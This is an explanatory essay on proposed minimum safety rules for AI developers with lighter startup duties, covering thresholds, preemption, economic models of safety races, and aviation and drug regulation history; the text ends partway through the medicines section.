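# A minimum set of binding rules for all AI developers, with lighter duties for startups

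## What is a regulatory floor, and which AI developers would it bind?

A regulatory floor is a minimum duty that every covered firm must meet and may exceed. Under the proposal for artificial intelligence (AI), the law would set the least that developers must do about safety and leave them free to compete on everything above it, usually with lighter duties for startups. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws for the most powerful models, centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A month later, Congress was considering a national floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

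People in this debate disagree about which firms "all developers" covers, and they use "floor" in two senses that are easy to confuse.

### The building code and what lies above it

A building code is a familiar example of a regulatory floor. It sets the minimum that a house must have, such as a staircase people can get down in a fire, wiring of a safe grade, and walls that carry the load. Every builder has to meet it, from a one-person firm to a national chain, and any builder can exceed it. Some add sprinklers and thick insulation and charge more, while others build exactly to the code and compete on price. Buyers still choose on location, looks and cost, but builders may not sell a cheaper house by leaving out the fire exit.

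*The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, by Alex Bores, gives an example closer to software. Bores is the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. New York already requires companies that handle consumer data to maintain reasonable security measures and to notify the attorney general and affected customers of a breach. The attorney general can sue companies that fail to do so. These requirements are a minimum, so a bank can still spend ten times what the law requires and advertise that it does.

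The two examples differ in how exactly they state the minimum. Much of a building code consists of specific rules that an inspector can check with a tape measure, while "reasonable security" is a principle, and somebody has to decide what it requires in each case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off for frontier AI. Specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, while principles adapt better. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as regulators learn. Two people can therefore both support a floor but have very different laws in mind, because how much a principle requires is open to argument.

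### Compute, thresholds and safety frameworks

A developer here is a firm that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. A firm that only uses a model, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot, is not a developer. A startup that puts its own interface on another company's model without changing the model is not a developer either, and many AI startups do this.

Most of the American laws pick out developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This total is commonly abbreviated "FLOPs", which can be mistaken for a speed. State bills often use the figure of 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than three thousand years to do that many, and a hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. Only a rich firm can do this, which is partly why the figure appeals to lawmakers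 who want to leave small firms alone. They use compute as a stand-in for capability, because capability is harder to measure and a developer may not know it until the model exists.

"Frontier model" therefore has a loose meaning and a legal one. Schuett and colleagues use the loose one, which covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems of the day. That threshold moves whenever somebody releases a better model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) fixes the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. This seems to leave out a startup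 that adjusts somebody else's very large model on a small budget.

A coverage threshold is the level at which a duty begins to apply. Compute is the usual measure, but a legislature can also use revenue, as California does for its heavier duties, or spending on training, as a Michigan bill does. The level chosen greatly affects how many models are covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and commitments published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have covered about six times as many models. These are outside estimates, and all three of the largest models date from 2025, so the count today is probably higher.

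A compute threshold can also miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below California's threshold even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its safety rules) than comparable American models. Gains in efficiency could let a developer train a more dangerous model with less compute. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, and the European Union lets its AI Office designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk.

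The most common duty for developers over the threshold is to have a safety framework, a written account of how the developer assesses and reduces severe risks. SB 53 defines it as technical and organisational protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", where catastrophic means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars of property. A typical framework describes which capabilities the developer would regard as dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when it finds one, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The law can require a developer to write, publish and follow such a document without dictating most of its contents, so each developer, unlike a builder under a building code, drafts part of the rules it must follow.

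### Who "all developers" are

Taken literally, "all developers" means every firm that builds AI, whatever its size. Some rules in the European Union's AI Act apply this broadly. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities still constrain systems below its high-risk category. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, also apply below that category. The ban on harmful manipulation binds a two-person company as much as it binds Google. The high-risk category depends on a system's purpose, so a diagnostic tool can fall into it however small its maker is. Floors this broad usually require things that a small firm can manage, and often only that it refrain from something.

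Many American proposals for binding rules on all AI developers would cover only developers of frontier models, not thousands of AI companies. Lehane (2026) presents OpenAI's version in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, arguing that mandatory national requirements should apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems, and not to startups. Such rules would still bind every frontier laboratory, including any that has never signed a voluntary promise.

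Tiered duties grow with the size of the firm or the capability of its model. CSIS reports that the EU AI Act gives developers of every general-purpose model trained with at least 10^23 operations two basic duties: technical documentation and a copyright policy. From 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems. California's SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, and its text puts lighter duties on those with less than $500 million in annual revenue, although CSIS describes the Act as covering only developers at or above that threshold.

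Suppose a startup with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A ban that covers every firm would bind it, and a frontier-only law without tiers would treat it exactly like OpenAI. SB 53 would require it to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but not to write a safety framework. If the startup instead got similar capabilities from a twentieth of the compute, SB 53 would no longer apply to it, and the ban would be the only one of these rules that still did. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

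"Minimum rules for all developers, with lighter duties for startups" most naturally describes tiered duties, but supporters often defend it with analogies that fit the literal meaning, a minimum that binds every developer. Bores, for example, compared the RAISE Act to New York's data-security rules. The two take the same form, but the data-security rules cover any business that handles New Yorkers' information, whereas the version of the RAISE Act he was defending covered companies that spend over $100 million to train the most capable models.

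### Two uses of "floor, not ceiling"

In American federal law, a regulatory floor is a form of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) describes floor preemption as a federal minimum with a clause that saves stricter state laws. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but leaves stronger ones in place. A ceiling stops states from demanding more than the federal standard. Congress does not always have to state a ceiling explicitly. Sykes and Vanatko (2019), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, note that the Supreme Court has found state laws in conflict with a federal goal of setting a regulatory "ceiling" for certain products. The wording of the saving clause in any AI statute is therefore important.

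California's attorney general used the phrase in this federal sense in a letter to Congress, saying that any federal AI law should be a floor and not a ceiling, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption*. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues instead in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws. Both could accept the same duties for developers, but they disagree about whether states may add to them.

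The legal scholar Mingdong He uses the same words in a different sense. *A Floor, Not A Ceiling* (2026), whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), classifies draft rules by whether they prohibit conduct or license persons. In the paper's terms, a prohibition is a floor because anyone may build as long as they avoid what the law forbids, while a licensing requirement is a ceiling because nobody may proceed without permission. The paper's six-part test classifies a clause by its wording alone, so legislators can use it before they have settled how large the risks from AI are.

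The EU AI Act illustrates the test because it contains both floors and ceilings. Mingdong He classifies its articles on prohibited practices as floors and its conformity assessment procedures as a ceiling. In a conformity assessment, the provider of a high-risk system shows that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Providers must also register the system in an EU database, and they are presumed to comply if they follow the official European standards, as the commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. "Licensing persons" is a slightly loose name for this, since the assessment applies to a product, but both seem to require the firm to meet a condition before it can proceed. Mingdong He thinks such requirements are appropriate for medicines but not for frontier AI research, an argument that rests partly on evidence about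 compliance costs for small firms.

Some proposals would require ordinary licences. Sharma (2025) would have the law require AI engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial products, much as doctors do. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares company proposals, including Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, under which a new regulator would license powerful models for deployment and data centres for training. A duty to publish a safety framework is harder to classify. Unlike a prohibition, it requires developers to do something, but they don't have to wait for an official's approval.

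The same law can be a floor in one use and a ceiling in the other. A federal statute that required a licence for every frontier model, but let the states add conditions, would be a floor to a preemption lawyer and a ceiling to Mingdong He. A federal ban on one dangerous practice that also barred the states from banning others would be a ceiling to the lawyer and a floor to He. Either law could still be a regulatory floor for the firms it binds, since it need not stop a developer from doing more than the minimum. The building code is mixed in this way too, since its standards are minimums but most towns also require a permit before digging starts.

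### What the rival camps want

Supporters of a floor want the government to set enforceable standards that bind every covered developer, regardless of what it has promised. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate to take this approach in September 2026. Supporters of voluntary commitments want firms to make public promises that no law enforces as such, like the Joint Commitment that the White House and some leading AI companies released in 2026. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path to self-regulation. Supporters of a pause want developers to halt training or release above a stated level, for a period or until conditions are met. The more ambitious proposals described in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) would pause AI self-improvement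 or prohibit "superintelligence" outright. Those who want no new rules would rely on the laws that already govern each industry, which is Lorica's own default.

The large companies do not fit neatly into these camps. Lehane asks for mandatory national rules, a voluntary industry effort that starts before they are in place, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Pielemeier and colleagues read Anthropic as wanting an agency that can block a dangerous release and a global body that could pause or slow releases. Meta rejects review before release but would give the government models that are still in training, along with staff to accompany them.

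## How can a minimum rule make a market work better?

Economists can explain why OpenAI would ask the government to bind it without assuming goodwill on the company's part. Safety work takes money and time, and customers mostly can't see how much of it a developer has done, so they won't pay much extra for it. Some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it, and the developer doesn't pay for that harm unless somebody sues. A careful developer therefore pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, while a careless rival can charge less or launch sooner.

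Bores gives the example of two companies. Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. In the next round, A cuts its testing to three months, then later to two, and then to one. Both companies might prefer everyone to test for six months, but neither can make that happen alone. The same reasoning applies to any developer with a competitor, including a startup, although most formal models of AI races cover only a few frontier laboratories.

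### Two developers and a fine

In a made-up example, two developers each decide whether to test a model properly before release. If both test, each earns 80. If both skip the tests, each earns only 70, because accidents hurt the whole industry. If only one skips, it earns 110 and the other earns 50.

| What one developer earns | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 80 | 50 |
| It skips | 110 | 70 |

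Skipping tests raises a developer's earnings from 80 to 110 if its rival tests, and from 50 to 70 if its rival skips them too. Since skipping earns more either way, both developers skip, and each earns 70 instead of the 80 it would have earned if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a law then requires testing, a developer that skips it faces an expected penalty equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Skipping gains a developer at most 30, so an expected penalty above 30 makes testing the better choice whatever its rival does. At 40, for example, a developer that skips while its rival tests earns 70, compared with 80 if it tests. Both developers therefore test, neither pays the fine, and each earns 10 more than it did without the law. An expected penalty of 25 would deter a developer whose rival skips, since it would earn 45 by skipping and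 50 by testing. It would not deter one whose rival tests, since that developer would earn 85 by skipping and 80 by testing, so one of the two would probably go on skipping.

If the regulator catches one skipper in four, the fine has to exceed 120. That is more than the 110 the skipper earns, so a startup with no other money couldn't pay it, and the fine would deter less than calculated. Catching half the skippers would lower the necessary fine to just over 60. If the paperwork for complying costs each developer more than 10, both are worse off than when they both skipped, although people at risk from accidents, who aren't in the table, may still be better off.

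Developers might try to agree among themselves to test. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that American antitrust law is an obstacle, since an agreement among competitors to hold back a product can look like a restriction of output. Even a small chance of prosecution may deter them. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, describes the same difficulty for any good whose quality buyers can't observe before purchase. Competition for customers can remove the extra profit that makes high quality worth producing. An industry association could sometimes protect that profit, but in the United States, generally only the government may regulate relations among firms.

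Real people don't follow the table exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a repeated race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% rather than 60%, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had just made one, which fits Bores's story. The failed prediction is a reason not to trust precisely calculated fines, though a company with lawyers may respond to a penalty more predictably than a participant in an experiment.

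### What buyers cannot see

The table assumes that customers don't reward the tester. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden quality can produce this result and even destroy a market. The seller of a used car knows its quality, while the buyer knows only the average quality of the cars for sale. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. Those cars average 0.5, so buyers would pay at most 0.75 for one. At a lower price, the better cars leave the market and the average falls again, so there is no price at which anyone trades.

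AI customers may be in a similar position. *When Life Gives You AI*, a 2026 user study that simulates a lemons market, starts from the observation that users often can't tell whether a system is broadly reliable before they commit to it. Akerlof lists some private remedies, including guarantees and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. The hope of a "race to the top", in which a careful firm wins customers and its rivals have to follow, depends on a remedy like these. Such remedies work better for faults that customers run into every week than for a disaster that may never happen to any of them.

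Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) examined minimum quality standards as a legal remedy. Akerlof's example can illustrate how such a standard could help. Suppose the law bans the sale of cars with quality below 1. At a price of 2, every remaining owner will sell, the cars average 1.5, and buyers value them at 2.25, so trade resumes. But the ban also excludes some cheap cars that buyers would have liked. A minimum of 1.9 would also let trade happen, but it would exclude 95% of the cars. Leland concluded that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best possible solution, and that an industry which sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Leland also calls these standards "licensing requirements", so the theory doesn't distinguish between floors and licences as Mingdong He does.

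Later work made the case more conditional. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that hidden quality causes a general problem but argued that this doesn't by itself justify a minimum standard, because the standard may not help under different assumptions about suppliers' costs. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably work better than licensing. Under certification, buyers can see who meets the standard and can still choose somebody cheaper who doesn't. That seems right for tax advisers, but it is less convincing for an AI model that a stranger could use to attack a hospital's computers, because the patients don't choose which model the attacker uses.

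### Competing above the floor

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, reached a more favourable result from different assumptions. In this model, buyers can tell good products from bad ones, and firms pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on price. A minimum standard forces the low-quality firm to improve, which makes it a closer rival to the high-quality firm. The high-quality firm already met the standard, but it raises its quality to set itself apart. The quality gap between the two firms still narrows, so prices fall relative to quality and all consumers are better off. Ronnen notes that the case for a standard is stronger when good products also benefit people other than the buyer, as safety products do.

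This is close to what supporters of an AI floor hope for when they talk about competition above the minimum. But such competition requires customers to see quality, whereas Akerlof's and Leland's arguments assume that they can't. If customers can't see how safe a model is, nobody will pay for safety above the floor, and developers will tend to do only the minimum. If customers can see it, hidden quality is no longer a reason for having the floor. A supporter can reply that customers see some kinds of safety and not others. A bank will soon notice that a chatbot gives its clients bad advice, but it may never learn that the same model would help somebody make a pathogen. Firms would then compete on the quality of the advice, and the law would have to deal with the pathogen risk largely alone.

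The firms may also like Ronnen's kind of floor less than the one in the table. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found that total welfare rises but industry profits fall, because the products become more alike and firms compete harder on price. They also found that if the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. A frontier laboratory that publishes its own safety framework before the legislature writes a law could have a similar effect, even if it doesn't intend to.

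Ronnen's result also depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed cost of quality but had firms choose how much to sell, with the price adjusting afterwards. Under this form of competition, called Cournot competition, firms compete less intensely than they do on price, and even a mildly restrictive standard lowers total welfare. It isn't obvious which model fits AI developers, who commit to data centres years ahead but can cut prices overnight.

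Valletti left out harm to outsiders. *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) includes it and finds that a standard does raise welfare if the harm is large enough. In the paper's numerical example, the standard raises the worse product's quality by about 10%, the better one's by less than 0.2%, and total welfare by about 0.6%. Welfare rises only if the parameter for the harm from each unit of pollution exceeds roughly 0.087, and the example sets it at 0.1. Pollution in this model depends only on how much the firms sell. A safer AI model would presumably do less harm per sale, which should strengthen the case for a minimum standard. But a legislature would need some estimate of the harm to know whether it was large enough, and nobody has a reliable one for catastrophic AI risks.

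### Which firm in the chain should the floor bind?

Many AI products involve two firms. One trains a general model, and the other, often a startup, adapts it for doctors or lawyers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a minimum safety rule that binds only the second firm can make the product less safe.

The paper's simplest example sets all costs and revenues to 1. If the two firms split the revenue evenly and there is no law, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the law requires the adapting firm, here the startup, to deliver at least 0.49, the general developer knows that its partner must reach that level anyway, so it contributes nothing. The product's safety drops only slightly, to 0.49, but the startup loses nearly all its profit, which falls from about 0.19 to 0.005. The general developer's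 profit rises to about 0.25.

Binding both firms reverses the result. If the law requires the general developer to reach 0.5 and the adapting firm to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Without the law, neither firm would keep to such a deal, because each could gain by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation here as a commitment device, which is also how the fine works in the two-developer example.

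In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled several adapting firms that compete on quantity and did not find the backfiring effect, since a minimum never lowered investment in safety. A minimum below the level the market already provided changed nothing, and a very strict one could drive the general developer out of the market. Tsoy assumed perfect enforcement and left out catastrophic risks, so the result concerns ordinary faults such as bad advice or toxic answers.

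The disagreement affects whom "all developers" should include. A law for frontier developers binds only the first firm in the chain, while a broader law also binds any firm that substantially modifies the model. Laufer and colleagues' results favour covering both, although binding the general developer alone still raised safety slightly in all three products in their example with three adapting firms.

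### Races with a single winner

In a race to build the first very powerful AI, the winner may take most of the prize, which makes skipping more tempting than it is in an ordinary market. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A further number, e, measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each one chooses

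s = μ / (e × n), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

In the model, when capability matters as much as safety in winning the race (μ = 1) and each team thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams' enmity (e) falls by half, the chance drops to zero.

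The model contains no regulator, but suppose a law requires both teams to choose at least 0.8. They slow down equally, so each still wins half the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. A law that bound only one team would make that team lose more often, so in this kind of race "all developers" has to mean every team with a chance of winning, including those abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a state's borders.

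Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability. This weakens the case for laws that consist mostly of transparency duties. But the teams in their model choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any time. It finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. This model seems to fit AI companies better, since they watch each other too.

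Fudenberg and Koh also show that self-interested firms don't always race. If racing is likely enough to cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, they may hold back without any law. In the two-developer table, this would be like cutting the lone skipper's payoff from 110 to below 80. A minimum rule is therefore most useful where the danger to the firms is too small to restrain them, even if the danger to everybody else is large. Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on a safety threshold that advances steadily and that both firms can see.

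A minimum requirement for safety work might also regulate the wrong activity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule makes each laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If a common rule instead limits the share used to make models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked scenario, and the other figures depend on it, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Still, the difference between the two rules' effects is large, and a limit on speed is closer to a pause than to most of the minimum requirements that legislatures have considered.

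### Scales, labels and an unknown safe level

Supporters of a minimum rule can point to laws on weights and measures, which hardly anyone regards as a burden on markets. Such a law defines the kilogram and lets an inspector test a grocer's scale. It doesn't set the price of rice, and honest grocers gain because they no longer have to compete with rigged scales. Akerlof describes a market where buyers couldn't rely on what they were sold. In Indian bazaars, housewives had to pick out stones that had been added to the rice on purpose and matched to it in colour and shape. Every buyer spent time checking, and a trader with clean rice had no easy way to prove it.

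The comparison works well for facts that a developer knows and its customers don't, such as which tests it ran, what they found and whether the model has caused an accident. A disclosure law can require the developer to publish these facts and punish it for lying about them. Such a law doesn't require anybody to decide how safe a model should be.

A common standard works less well for the safe level than for a unit like the kilogram, because nobody knows how much testing makes a frontier model safe, not even its developer. In Akerlof's model, the market works normally if buyers and sellers share the same estimate of a car's quality, even a poor one. So when developers know as little as their customers, bad products don't drive out good ones in the way Akerlof described, and a label has no hidden information to reveal. The case for a minimum rule then has to rest on the harm to outsiders,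 who don't read the label.

Bores's comparison with New York's data-security rules is closer, because nobody knows the exact safe level for data security either. Bores points out that the attorney general has won cases under those rules and that Wall Street didn't move away after the state introduced security rules for financial institutions in 2017. This is decent evidence that firms could bear the rules, but it doesn't show how many breaches the rules prevented. Breaches are also common enough for courts and companies to learn from them what is reasonable, whereas they could learn this way about catastrophic AI failures only after several had happened.

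A legislature can partly avoid this by requiring work that an inspector can check, such as running tests, reporting the results and fixing the problems they reveal, and by revising the list of requirements as evidence comes in. The law in the two-developer example does roughly this, since it requires testing but doesn't guarantee safety. But a developer can test for six months and look for the wrong things, and the inspector may not know enough to notice.

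## How were floors built in aviation, medicines and cars?

The first regulators of aircraft, medicines and cars also knew less than the firms they inspected. In the United States, makers of aircraft and medicines must satisfy the government before they sell their products, while car makers certify their own vehicles and face recalls if they are wrong. The minimum rules for medicines and cars bind every maker, as the proposed AI rules would bind every developer. Aviation has separate rules for airlines, small carriers and private flyers, so it is the best of the three for studying what happens to tiered duties as an industry grows.

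### Airlines that wanted a regulator

In 1925 the United States had no national policy on civil flying. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, describes an airline industry that faced a sceptical public and had inadequate aircraft and no liability insurance. Investors in air transport pressed the government for safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) short biography of the first federal aviation regulator. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", though Downs considers this not quite accurate.

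Airlines probably supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because one operator's crash could frighten passengers away from all of them, a motive like that of the two developers who would both prefer testing. But the Act also gave airlines lit airways and other navigation aids at public expense, so their support is weaker evidence that firms welcome safety rules.

The Act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. The department issued its first regulations on the last day of 1926. They required a licence and an identification number for every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, and licences for its pilots and mechanics. Inspectors began testing individual aircraft, and the department began issuing type certificates, which approve a design. Operators who failed to apply faced a $500 fine, while those who applied on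 time could keep flying for some months while they waited for a decision.

Congress limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying, partly to satisfy defenders of states' rights, but it made everyone who used the airways follow the same traffic rules. The minimum requirements were therefore lighter for private flyers than for commercial operators. According to accident figures for late 1929 reported in Time magazine, someone who flew 10,000 miles a year could expect to die in the 106th year on scheduled airliners, and in the 37th on sightseeing trips and other casual flights. The rules can't explain all of the difference, because the airlines probably also had better equipment and more practised pilots.

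Small operators did complain of favouritism a few years later, but about mail contracts rather than safety rules. In 1930 MacCracken, who had left the government for private practice, chaired meetings between the postmaster general and the large airlines about mail routes. Three big airlines got most of the contracts. The government cancelled all the mail contracts in 1934 after a Senate investigation.

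### A lighter tier that outgrew its reasons

From 1953, aircraft weighing no more than 12,500 pounds at take-off counted as small. They could carry fewer than ten passengers on demand under lighter rules, later known as Part 135. Major airlines followed the stricter Part 121, and private flyers still follow a basic set of operating rules, Part 91. The weight limit stood in for the kind of flying an operator did, much as training compute stands in for an AI model's capability.

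The 12,500-pound limit stopped being a good dividing line in the late 1960s. According to FAA's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995), manufacturers began to build aircraft that stayed under the limit but carried close to twenty people. Some air taxi firms used them to run what were in effect small airlines. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, the major airlines left many small towns and these commuter airlines replaced them. By 1993, about 25 million passengers a year were flying under the lighter rules, many on tickets that a major airline had sold.

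*Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (Moore, 1995), a report for Congress, describes safety protections that commuter passengers lacked. A large airline needed a licensed dispatcher, who helped the pilot plan each flight and then radioed weather updates. A commuter pilot could do all of this alone, between flights. Only large airlines had to train their ground crews in de-icing.

The FAA rewrote the lighter tier in 1978 and then made about 40 further changes. Fatal accidents on scheduled commuter flights fell from one per 92,000 flying hours in 1978 to one per 775,000 in 1994, but that was still four times the rate of the large carriers. In December 1994 a commuter aircraft crashed near Raleigh-Durham, killing 15 of the 20 people on board. A year later the FAA moved all scheduled flights with 10 to 30 passenger seats under the airline rules.

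The government expected this to cost 62 cents per passenger on aircraft with 10 to 19 seats and 30 cents on those with 20 to 30. The FAA compromised on some equipment and allowed longer deadlines, FlightGlobal reported. An industry group still complained later that many 19-seat aircraft had become "too expensive to operate profitably" and asked for the old rules back, but the FAA refused, according to FlightGlobal. It is hard to say how many airlines the change closed, because by Moore's count the number of commuter and regional airlines had already fallen from about 250 in 1978 to about 140 before the new rules took effect.

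The effect on safety is also hard to isolate. Airlines under Part 121 had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The number fell even though Part 121 by then included commuter airlines, but new cockpit equipment and better training were also introduced over the same years.

Operators have since found another gap. A public charter rule lets a Part 135 firm sell advance bookings on a regular schedule if the aircraft has no more than 30 seats. Its pilots can hold a commercial licence, which takes 250 flight hours, instead of the 1,500-hour certificate that Part 121 requires. In AVweb's *FAA Wants To Close Airline/Charter Loophole*, the FAA calls some of these flights "essentially indistinguishable" from airline flights. An AI law that exempts models below 10^26 operations would give developers a similar reason to stay just below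 that threshold, and they could do so more quickly than a manufacturer can design an aircraft.

### Small aircraft and the 737 MAX

In 2017 the FAA rewrote its design rules for small aeroplanes but still required approval before sale. The old rules often gave exact figures. For example, a stall warning had to begin at least 5 knots above the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift. The new rules, which cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats, require a "clear and distinctive" warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall. A manufacturer can show compliance by following an industry standard that the FAA has accepted or by proposing its own method. Some requirements are stricter for aeroplanes with more seats.

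The FAA made the change largely because the detailed rules made certifying new technology, including safety equipment, slow and expensive. Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite order for AI, starting with principles and adding rules as regulators learn. The FAA could loosen its wording because engineers had spent decades learning how much warning a pilot needs. Neither regulators nor developers have an equivalent of the 5-knot figure to rely on for frontier models.

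How well approval before sale works also depends on who approves the product. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking for it. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, which the company was hurrying to sell in competition with an Airbus model. The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. False signals triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

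Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and as a result airline pilots' manuals left it out. In 2020 Congress tightened supervision of the authorised employees but kept delegation, presumably because the FAA couldn't do without it. An AI regulator would also be short of experts, since most people who understand frontier models work for the firms that build them.

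### Medicines and approval before sale

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine made with a poisonous solvent. It had not tested the medicine for safety, and no federal law required it to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies file evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

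The 1962 amendments followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Under the amendments, a company must wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, and must show in controlled studies that the drug works for its stated use. In Mingdong He's terms, this is a ceiling because nobody may sell a drug without permission.

Small drug makers have to run the same trials as large ones, but they get help with fees. The FDA charges several million dollars to review an application that includes clinical data, and it waives this fee for the first application from a firm with fewer than 500 employees. The trials are still the expensive part. By the early 1970s, the industry already estimated that a new drug took more than ten million dollars and eight to ten years to develop.

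The best-known criticism of the 1962 law came from the economist Sam Peltzman in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 39 a year in 1951–54, 42 in 1955–58 and 44 in 1959–62, but only 17 in 1963–66 and 15 in 1967–70. Peltzman also fitted a model to the earlier years to estimate what would have happened without the law. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, compared with the actual 16, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an account by critics of the agency. He found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen.

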